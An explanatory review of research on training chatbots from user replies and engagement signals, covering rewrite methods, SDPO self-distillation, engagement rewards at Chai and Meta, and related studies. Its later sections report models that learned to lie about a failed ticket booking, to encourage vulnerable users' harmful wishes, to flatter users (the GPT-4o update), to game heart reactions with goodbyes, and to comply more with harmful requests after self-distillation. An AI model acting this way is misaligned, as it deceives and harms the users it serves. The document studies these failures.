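| Rewrites with the reply | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards without the persona | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Rewards with the persona | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Seeing the user's complaint added about 6 points in the WildChat conversations but only about 1 on the two general benchmarks. The results are therefore closer to those of Liu and colleagues than they appear from the headline gains. In both studies, most of the improvement came from new answers written without the complaint, although here including it did no harm.

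Filtering probably explains much of the remaining difference. Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original answer, and also removed pairs of low overall quality. Liu and colleagues trained on all of their new answers, including any that were worse responses to the original message. Without the filters, Jin and colleagues' gain on WildChat conversations fell from about 23 points to 2.5, much less than the 14 points from rewrites that never used the reply but apparently went through the same filters. So the reward model contributed more to the gain than the users' words did.

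Some of the noise that the filters removed may have come from how the researchers prepared the data. They didn't want to train Llama on ChatGPT's text, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write the chatbot's side of each conversation. But the users had been replying to ChatGPT, so a complaint such as "too long" no longer made sense if Llama's replacement was already short.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) also found that unfiltered complaints can do harm in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*. Their system, UNO, turns each complaint into a few short rules, such as "use plain language", and has the model revise its answer to follow them. Before training, UNO has the model predict the rules from the request alone, then compares these predictions with the rules drawn from the complaints, across groups of similar requests.

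If the two are close, UNO trains on the revised answers with DPO. If they are far apart, the complaints may contain information the model lacks or may be noise, and the model can't reliably tell which. For these groups, UNO leaves the main model unchanged and trains a critic to predict what users would object to in a draft. The main model then uses these criticisms to revise the draft before the user sees it. UNO also uses the critic when direct training fails a test on held-out data. This design is cautious, but the main model learns directly only from complaints it could nearly have predicted.

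Wang and colleagues tested UNO with simulated users on two models and four kinds of task, and it beat the untrained model in all eight cases. Ordinary DPO on the same preference pairs did worse than the untrained model in five of the eight, as did SFT. Switching from SFT to DPO is therefore not enough to make such data safe to use. It may still help once the data are clean, because Jin and colleagues got better results from DPO than from SFT on their filtered answers.

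The source of the new answers also matters. Liu and colleagues took theirs from GPT-4o-mini, which was much stronger than the models they trained, so those models could learn a lot even from answers written without the complaint. Llama rewrote its own answers and had less to gain from trying again, so the user's reply could make more difference.

The results also depend on the evaluation, because answers shaped by a complaint do better when the judge has information about what the user wanted. In the LMSYS comparison, answers written with the complaint beat those written without it 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't. On WildFeedback's test set, Llama 3 trained on complaints beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons, and in 50.8% when the judge was given a checklist of the user's preferences. Jin and colleagues found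 their larger gains with a judge that was given the user's earlier conversations.

Giving the judge this information is reasonable if the aim is to serve a particular user, but less suitable for testing how a model should answer a stranger. In a study by Jin and colleagues, ten people also compared the answers and preferred the model trained on user-guided rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. They didn't compare this model with the version trained without the replies, so the evidence that the replies themselves helped still comes from an LLM judge.

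The same researchers report that the average score on four mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8% when simulated users pointed out which step of a solution was wrong. The simulation took the error locations from human annotators who had checked each step, so the result shows the value of explicit labels written as replies. Real users would often miss the error or point to the wrong step.

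UNO's test on real conversations has a different weakness, a possibly biased judge. Wang and colleagues report that UNO beat the other methods on data from WildFB, a part of WildChat. The judge was WildReward, a reward model that Peng and colleagues had trained on users' conversations. Such a model can score answers that nobody has replied to. But if it learned from labels that confuse complaints with new requests, or that leave out satisfied users, it may favour a policy trained on labels with the same faults. A comparison by people who hadn't seen the complaints would show whether the answers were also better for someone asking for the first time.

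## Can a model learn from replies without any labels?

The methods above all add a step between the user's reply and training. They classify whether the reply is a complaint, summarise what the user wanted, or produce a new answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which skips all three. SDPO shows the model the user's reply, has it rescore the answer the user was replying to, and trains it on the difference between the old and new scores.

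### Scoring the old answer twice

Let $x$ be the conversation up to the user's latest request, $y$ the answer and $o$ the follow-up message. The model first calculates the probability of each token of $y$, given $x$ and the earlier tokens of the answer. The researchers then add $o$ to the prompt, with a note that it is a future message the model should use to guide its answer. Without generating a new answer, the model recalculates the probability of each token of $y$ with the longer prompt. These second probabilities form the hindsight distribution.

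The training signal for token $i$, called its advantage, is the change in log-probability:

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's ordinary probability and $q_i$ is its probability once the model has seen the reply. The advantage is positive if the reply raises the token's probability and negative if the reply lowers it.

In the paper's example, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities in this table are invented to show the calculation for the first three tokens.

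| Token | Probability without the complaint (invented) | Probability with the complaint (invented) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| , | 0.80 | 0.04 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.56 | −0.22 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the comma, where the model went on instead of stopping. The word "water" receives little penalty because, once the comma is there, some kind of sentence is likely to follow whatever the user wants. As with edited drafts, DPO would be less precise, penalising everything from the comma onward.

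The training step then minimises

$$-\sum_i A_i \log p_i$$

with the advantages held fixed. This makes the comma less probable and leaves more probability for the alternatives, including ending the answer after "YES". The prompt in this step doesn't contain the complaint, so the model should learn to stop there without having to be told. On average, the update is the same as one that reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the ordinary distribution and the hindsight distribution at each token. The hindsight distribution stays fixed during the update. Otherwise the model could close the gap by learning to ignore the user's reply.

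SDPO is cheap compared with WildFeedback, because it needs only an extra pass over text that already exists.

However, the hindsight prompt contains the user's reply without the answer it refers to. When the model scores a token, its input includes only the part of the answer before that token. A reply such as "too formal" makes sense on its own, but "your third point is wrong" is hard to use before the third point appears.

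### The link to a hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues also relate the advantage to the user's reward, meaning how much an answer is really worth to them, which nobody observes. Their argument starts from a model of how users choose their replies:

$$p(o \mid x, y) \propto p(o \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y,o)}$$

The first factor is how common the reply is after this prompt in general, and $r(x,y,o)$ is the reward when the user sends reply $o$ after answer $y$. The argument also assumes that the language model treats the reply as a Bayesian reasoner would treat evidence:

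$$\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)} \propto p(o \mid x, y)$$

Here $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the whole answer before and after it sees the reply.

Under these assumptions, the advantage of a whole answer, averaged over the replies it might get, equals

$$r(x, y) - \log Z(x, y)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the average reward and $Z(x,y)$ is the term that makes the probabilities of the replies add up to 1. The researchers conclude that SDPO can be seen as implicitly maximising the user's reward. They describe the assumptions as clearly idealised and offer the result as an interpretation.

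It is weak even as an interpretation, because $Z$ depends on the answer and can cancel the reward. If an answer is worth 10 to the user whatever they reply, $\log Z$ is also 10 and the advantage is 0. The advantage is also 0 for an answer worth −10 whatever they reply. The formula measures how much an answer changes the replies users send, so an answer that gets an unusual complaint can score as well as one that gets unusual thanks.

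The Bayesian assumption also gives the wrong result in the paper's own example. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "YES" and "YES, water is wet.", and users complain after 90% of the long answers and 1% of the short ones. Given only a complaint, the probability that the answer was the long one is 0.90/0.91, or about 99%. A Bayesian hindsight distribution would therefore make the long answer more probable. SDPO makes it less probable because its prompt includes an instruction to use the message as guidance. How well SDPO works depends on how well the model follows that instruction, which only experiments can show.

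### Training on logged conversations

For the main experiment, the researchers used WildFeedback, a set of conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected from WildChat because they contained user feedback. About 14,000 of them had at least one follow-up message. The researchers split these at every reply, which gave around 50,000 interactions, each with a conversation history, an answer and the next message. SDPO did not use the dataset's preference pairs or summaries.

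The table shows the results for two Qwen3 models. Like AlpacaEval 2, ArenaHard-v2 uses an LLM judge, and it has separate scores for hard prompts (mathematics and coding) and creative writing. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
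|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, SDPO on WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, SDPO on unfiltered WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, SDPO on WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT on the logged answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 12.6 | 51.2 |

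With WildFeedback, Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark, though mostly by small amounts. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on hard prompts. Two versions of Olmo3 7B gained 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and less than half a point on IFEval. The paper gives no margins of error for these benchmarks, so gains of around a point could be due to chance.

The large gain for Qwen3-4B may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tried four learning rates on this model and don't explain which scores guided their choice. They then used the same rate for all the other models. They suggest that SDPO works best when a model can reliably interpret the user's reply, and that smaller models get a weaker signal. That fits the loss on hard prompts, but the smaller Qwen model also had by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval.

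SDPO itself uses no labels, but GPT-4o's labels had helped to select the WildFeedback conversations, which make up roughly 3% of WildChat. The proper test of learning without labels is therefore the unfiltered run, which used 14,000 random WildChat conversations and kept everything else the same. Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 on IFEval, but lost 0.6 on hard prompts. The benefit was small, but the random conversations also did little harm, unlike the unfiltered complaints in the studies by Jin and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues.

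### Why imitating the logged answers failed

A sceptic might suspect that SDPO improves a model simply by exposing it to more conversations. To check this, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with ordinary SFT on the same logged answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell by half, from 37.9 to 18.9. (The paper's text describes a substantial decline on all benchmarks, but its table shows creative writing rising from 8.0 to 12.6.)

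SFT did badly because it makes every token of every logged answer more probable. Some of the answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model that does worse than Qwen3-4B on many of these benchmarks. Users had also expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, so SFT trained the model on many answers that people had complained about. SDPO can lower the probability of the parts of an answer that become less likely when the model is given the user's complaint.

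The comparison rules out imitation as the source of the gains but doesn't show that the users' words produced them. Adding almost any text to the prompt changes the model's probabilities, and an instruction to use that text as guidance might make the model's answers more careful whatever the text is. A better control would pair each answer with a reply from another conversation, or with a fixed request such as "please improve this". Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for rewritten answers and found that the user's complaint often added little or did harm. The SDPO paper also doesn't compare its method with DPO on WildFeedback's preference pairs, which come from the same conversations.

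Another problem is that SDPO is designed for a model that learns from replies to its own answers, but the answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Training can therefore target phrases that Qwen would never have written, and it corrects Qwen's faults only where the other models shared them. The researchers acknowledge that this version of the objective is biased. But it keeps each complaint with the answer that caused it, whereas Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's.

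### Adapting to simulated users

If a model can learn from each reply as it arrives, it could also adapt to one person over time. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this by having language models play users and comment on answers that the model being trained had just written.

The first simulated user wanted concise, casual summaries that were easy for beginners. Qwen3-4B wrote the summaries, and Qwen3-8B played the user. The judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. The researchers updated the model once every 16 interactions, so it passed 85% after about three updates. The trained model did as well as the original model with the user's preferences written in its prompt, and sometimes better.

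After 250 interactions, they reversed the preferences so that the user wanted detailed, professional summaries, and the model soon changed its style to match. In a longer test, they trained Qwen3-8B on three preferences in turn, such as avoiding emojis, leaving out filler praise and using less formatting, for 500 interactions each. The preferences were compatible, and the model learned the later ones without losing the earlier ones.

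These results show that SDPO can learn a style quickly from clear feedback. They show much less about learning from real users, because the simulation removed most of the difficulty of real replies. The simulator was instructed to say very briefly whether the answer matched the user's profile and to give no other feedback. A real person may reply with a new question, complain about something else or say nothing.

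The scoring was equally favourable, because Qwen3-8B was both the user and the judge in the first test and worked from the same profile in both roles. The judge's instructions were to consider only style and ignore factual accuracy, so a short, casual summary could win even if it got the main point wrong. The researchers found Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B too unreliable as users and judges for the longer test, so they used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. This makes the longer test more trustworthy than the one behind the 85% figure, although Claude also played both roles.

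Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) came closest to an independent replication in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, though they also used simulated users. They ran a version of the method on three newer models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The trained models won 84.5% to 89.0% of comparisons with the originals, averaged over tests after 50 to 250 interactions. The gains therefore don't depend on one family of models or one judge.

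Hwang and colleagues also found that self-distillation with Gemma 4 began well but got worse as the interactions accumulated. They argue that training on raw conversations leaves it unclear which preferences the model has learned and whether these apply elsewhere. In their alternative, the model keeps a written list of guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises the list as new replies arrive. The model has this list both when it answers and when it rescores the answer in hindsight. The list and a running summary of the conversations together raised the win rates by 3 to 4 percentage points.

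### Which part of a reply should the model learn from?

Real replies often contain several messages. Someone might write, "The date is wrong, and could you explain it with a cooking analogy? Then write me a poem about it." SDPO puts the whole reply into the hindsight prompt, so the correction, the optional preference and the new request can all affect the old answer's scores. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that these parts should affect the model differently.

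Their method, SLIFT, has the model split each reply and sort the parts. A correction that any good answer to the original request would need, such as the right date, changes the model's general behaviour through self-distillation. An optional preference, such as the analogy, trains a separate component that determines when a similar change would suit a later answer. The poem has no effect. Li and colleagues also add a loss term that keeps the model's behaviour close to what it would be without the feedback, which should limit unintended changes.

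Kleine Buening and colleagues present evidence that SDPO can already ignore some irrelevant replies. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero across the email. This was one of 24 examples they chose for illustration, and an easy one because the two requests are unrelated. A closely related request, such as one for a Paris travel plan after one for Rome, is more likely to change the old answer's scores. Such requests may partly explain the small loss on hard prompts after training on unfiltered WildChat.

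Even a clear complaint may not identify the mistake. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared kinds of feedback for a model that solves problems step by step. Criticism that followed the model's own steps improved its results by 5.3 points more than a reference solution did, because it changed the scores mainly where the reasoning had failed. Chatbot users' replies rarely contain such detailed criticism.

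This difficulty grows when a model acts as an agent, taking many separate actions to complete a task. *HINT-SD* (2026) reports that applying SDPO to the whole sequence can spread the correction over actions that were already right. It instead finds the action that caused the failure and trains only on that. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), which turns the user's next message into both a score and a hint, identifies stability as the central challenge of training on hints. One of its remedies is to cap the size of the change in a token's log-probability. In the invented example above, such a cap would keep the comma's −3.00 from dominating the update.

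### A test with real shoppers

In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to replies from real customers of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, but they used labels. A language model first sorted the replies into types and explained what had gone wrong, and the researchers dropped replies that changed the subject. The shopping agent then rescored its answer using the original answer, the customer's reply, the reply's type and the explanation.

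The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 7,437 replies and tested it on 812 others. They used DeepSeek-V3.2, which had also sorted the replies, to judge whether each new answer dealt with the problem the customer raised in their reply. Self-distillation increased the success rate from about 54% to 60%. The complaints were real, so this is better evidence than a simulation, but no customer saw the new answers.

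The benefit varied with the type of reply. About two-thirds of the replies added a requirement that the agent could in principle have worked out for itself, and the success rate on these rose from 46% to 53%. The rate stayed at 52% when customers pointed out that the agent had ignored something they had already asked for, but the test included only 65 such cases.

SFT on selected answers from the logs again did worse than no training, with a success rate of 41%. Unlike in the WildFeedback experiment, the likely cause is that the logs didn't include the agent's reasoning, so SFT taught the model to answer without thinking first. The original model scored about the same (39%) with its reasoning switched off.

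Zhang and colleagues also used conversations that ended without a reply, which SDPO has to skip. They replaced the missing message with a note on whether the customer had bought anything. In one of their examples, a customer asked for clothes that could arrive the same day, the agent offered items that would arrive the next day, and the customer left without replying or buying. The researchers call this a complete rejection, which is reasonable given the later delivery. But counting every conversation that ends without a reply as a rejection would repeat the mistake of treating uncopied answers as bad.

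### When the reply pushes the wrong way

SDPO depends on how the model interprets a reply. If a user wrongly insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a model that defers to users will assign "Canberra" a lower probability after reading the reply, and training will make the correct answer less likely. Qwen3-8B's steady score on MMLU-Pro suggests that such cases didn't damage its general knowledge in the WildChat experiments.

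Pressure towards unsafe behaviour is harder to dismiss. If a model refuses a dangerous request and the user replies, "Stop lecturing me and answer", the hindsight prompt includes an instruction to treat that message as guidance. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't by itself distinguish a harmless correction from attempted manipulation, and that continual personalisation would give users repeated chances to manipulate the model. They suggest, but didn't test, adding principles to the hindsight prompt to govern how the model interprets feedback. None of their benchmarks measured whether the trained models still refused harmful requests.

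A later experiment found that a model can become less safe even when the replies aren't hostile. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used a similar set-up with simulated users and a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They trained it on 20 harmful requests that it had previously refused or answered safely. The simulated users were instructed to accept refusals, and they praised the early ones. After repeated rounds of self-distillation, the model still complied with up to 55% of the harmful requests in a separate benchmark, compared with 31% before training. The figure reached 64% in a variant where the model learned from answers written with the feedback already in the prompt.

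These are peak figures, from the stage of training at which the models scored worst on safety. In early tests by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training only on random harmless requests did not have this effect, so the result doesn't imply that SDPO makes every model unsafe. But a public chatbot's logs will contain some harmful requests, and mixing in random harmless ones didn't prevent the problem. Removing hostile replies from the logs wouldn't prevent it either, since the replies in this experiment were friendly and supported the refusals. A developer would need to test the model's refusals after each round of training.

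## What goes wrong when a model is optimised for user behaviour?

A chatbot can get a reply by being useful, but also by asking a question or starting an argument, and training that rewards replies rewards all three alike. Pang and colleagues provided early evidence of this problem in 2023 by comparing several signals on one chatbot, BlenderBot. They used a separate classifier for each signal to choose among the bot's candidate messages.

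Crowdworkers compared the chosen messages with the original bot's. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen messages won minus the percentage they lost. GPT-3.5 judged whether messages were controversial or unfriendly.

| Reply that the classifier looked for | Lead over the original bot (points) | Controversial messages (%) | Unfriendly messages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
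| None (the original bot) | – | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| At least 5 words, positive or neutral | +8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Selecting for long replies gave the largest lead, 12 points. Selecting for any reply at all gave no lead and raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%. Pang and colleagues suspect that these messages provoked users into replying once more. Selecting for joyful replies halved the share from 17% to 8.5% and still gave a lead of 9.5 points.

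The evidence that optimising for joy helps is stronger than the evidence that optimising for replies does harm. Each percentage comes from 200 messages, so the fall to 8.5% is about 2.6 standard errors and the rise to 24.5% about 1.9. The rise in unfriendly messages from 9% to 12.5% amounts to seven messages and could easily be due to chance. A clearer side effect was that the bot asked for information more often, in 41% to 60% of the messages chosen with the six signals, compared with 32.5% of its original messages. Under three of the signals, the share of messages that both asked for information and were off-topic rose from 3% to 8%.

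Adding joy to reply length is a simple way to combine rewards, and it worked in this test. Filtering might help too, but Pang and colleagues didn't test it directly. They left out comparisons where the new message was off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, but didn't have the bot pick other messages instead. In the remaining comparisons, the lead from rewarding long replies grew to about 16 points and the lead from rewarding joyful ones to about 17. They also point out that a bot that avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice.

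### Longer conversations and return visits

A company that runs a social chatbot may want long conversations for their own sake. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research tried to lengthen conversations on its app, where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. For each reply, a version of GPT-J 6B fine-tuned on novels generated four candidate messages, and a small reward model selected the one to send.

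The researchers trained three reward models on users' behaviour. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether they would accept the message without pressing the button that generates a new one, and the third whether they would do both. The researchers tested each model on a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

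| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of messages regenerated | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the message | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is fairly convincing, but the gap between the last two isn't. According to the paper's abstract, conversations up to 70% longer translate into a retention gain of over 30%, but in the test that produced the retention figure, conversations were only 16.8% longer.

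*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo, found a similar conflict. It reports that people who had very long sessions with Zo had fewer sessions, and that people with many sessions had shorter ones. These are correlations, and some people may have satisfied their curiosity in one long chat.

Irvine and colleagues don't report any reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward. But their tests measured only engagement, so a character that provoked people into replying would have counted as a success. Engagement also depends on things other than a message's content. Delaying each message by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%.

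### How Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye

Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy on heart reactions, a borderline kind of explicit feedback, and tested it on the public. They first trained a reward model, based on Llama 3 8B, to predict hearts using a million examples. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of examples with a heart to 10%.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3) and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from Meta AI users in an A/B test.

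| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is only about 280 extra hearts per million messages, on top of roughly 1,000. The 9.7% increase is less certain than the paper suggests. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, but the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although Meta randomised users, not prompts. A few people who use hearts often could have produced many of the reactions, and an interval that allowed for this might include zero.

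The version with the highest weight on hearts began to say goodbye when users weren't ending the chat. When one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly answered "Bye!" and wished them a good rest of the day. People often use a heart to end a chat, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, and the policy then produced more goodbyes. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their messages with about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

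BlenderBot, by contrast, asked more questions when Pang and colleagues selected for responses likely to get a reply. Optimising for each signal reinforced whatever tended to accompany it in the logs, which was continuing the conversation in one case and ending it in the other. A developer therefore needs to know when and why people produce a signal to list the likely hacks in advance. Coding tools have the same problem. Cursor's Composer, for example, learned to avoid bad rewards without writing better code.

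Optimising for hearts also reduced safety. People rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model penalised refusals even when they were right. Han and colleagues tried using a safety classifier to remove such cases from its training data, but this made only a marginal difference. They relied instead on the separate safety reward, which may have limited the decline, but both versions trained on hearts still scored lower on safety than the baseline.

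Combining rewards only partly worked. At the lower weight, helpfulness fell by 4% and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes, although "bye" still appeared nearly three times as often as before. The largest gain in hearts, 28%, came with a 16% fall in helpfulness, which doesn't fit the claim in the paper's introduction that hearts rose "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Reward models produced the helpfulness and safety scores, so the scores don't measure how much worse the answers were for users.

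When the reward is a weighted sum of helpfulness and hearts, a policy can make up for a less helpful answer by getting more hearts. Han and colleagues suggest that future work could instead count hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. An answer that included a goodbye in the middle of a task would then gain nothing from its friendliness.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. According to the paper, this helps developers diagnose a hack and then reward some behaviours and penalise others. In Meta's case, a developer could reward hearts but penalise conversations that ended early. Someone would still have to notice which behaviour reveals the hack and judge correctly whether that behaviour is good or bad for users.

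### When people do more than they want to

Even a signal without such side effects can mislead if people don't always do what they would choose on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. But if the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

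Kleinberg and colleagues mathematically model a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour. Each user has a reflective side, which knows how much it wants, and an impulsive side, which reacts only to the item on the screen. The paper treats the reflective side's wishes as what the user really wants. The researchers had posts and videos in mind, but an item could also be a chatbot's answer.

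Let $v$ be the average value of an item to the user and $W$ the value of spending the same time on something else. After each item, the reflective side wants another with probability $q$. Whatever it wants, the impulsive side continues with probability $p$. If the user visits at all, the expected net value $S$ of a session and its expected length $T$ are

$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

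The first term in each formula covers the items the user wants. The second covers the items they consume on impulse after they have had enough, each of which gives them no benefit and leaves them worse off by $W$.

Suppose an answer is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1. A developer has a chatbot whose users want five answers per session on average and then stop. The developer could make the chatbot useful for more tasks, so that people want nine answers, or add teasing questions that make it hard to leave.

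| Version | Answers wanted | Answers on impulse | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current ($q = 4/5$, $p = 0$) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More useful ($q = 8/9$, $p = 0$) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to leave ($q = 4/5$, $p = 5/6$) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

A developer who chose by session length would pick the last version, which leaves users no better off than if they had never opened the app. The paper shows more generally that if a platform can change only $p$, the value that maximises session length reduces the user's net benefit to zero. If $p$ goes any higher, people stop visiting altogether, so the developer would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

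Other changes raise engagement and benefit together, as in the second version. With a third kind, content that is harder to leave is also more enjoyable, so benefit rises with engagement at first and later falls. The developer can't tell which case applies from session length alone.

Return visits are better evidence in this model, because the reflective side decides whether to open the app. They would fit Chai's results if the reward model that predicted continuation had partly selected messages that were hard to leave, but Irvine and colleagues collected no data that could confirm this. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, so it can't distinguish a version worth 9 from one worth 1. The model also leaves out habits that build up over time. Someone who comes to depend on a chatbot may keep returning while getting less and less out of it.

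The paper offers a theory of how engagement can mislead but does not estimate how often it does. The effect may be weaker in chat than in a video feed, because a person has to type something to get another answer.

### Manipulation of a few users

In the potato-chip model, users fail to stop even though they misjudge nothing. A trained model can also win approval by deceiving people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, which doesn't need preference pairs. The trained model then talked to the simulated users again, and the cycle repeated.

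The researchers built four kinds of conversation in which the best-rated answer was often a harmful one:

| Conversation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a problem, as in therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
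| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
| Questions about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. They occurred in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters as well as in Llama 3 8B.

A model can learn to give bad answers even when few users reward them. In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did so to 2%. The model still learned to encourage these users' harmful wishes, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It identified the 2% from background information about each user, such as signs that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The researchers report that the model also targeted users when these traits were not stated directly.

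An average over all users would hardly reveal such a problem. Even if every answer to the vulnerable group were harmful, 98% of conversations would look normal. The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts).

As the first of two remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed examples from safety datasets into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. In the therapy conversations, it improved the benchmark scores while the model went on encouraging harmful wishes, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the problem was shrinking.

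The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful answers before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about the error, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Training continued to reward subtle cases that the filter missed. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter could recognise the final model's answers as harmful, but the model had learned to give them from borderline examples that passed the filter.

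No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected problems. They call their setup for advice on first-time harmful behaviour unrealistic. The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many users do. The training signal was also explicit, although a system that rewarded replies or return visits could create the same incentive. Self-distillation has a related weakness, since hostile users can steer the model through what they write.

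### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update made several changes, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

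Thumbs ratings are explicit labels, so this part of the episode is evidence about training on users' approval in general, not just on implicit signals. OpenAI presents its account as an early assessment. The company had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and in the post it reports no test in which it removed only the ratings.

Implicit signals played a part in the decision to release the update. OpenAI's small A/B tests track usage patterns as well as ratings, and the results looked good. A candidate version called HH stood out in these tests, according to a New York Times report that appeared in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. Daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at OpenAI, according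 to The Decoder's summary of the report.

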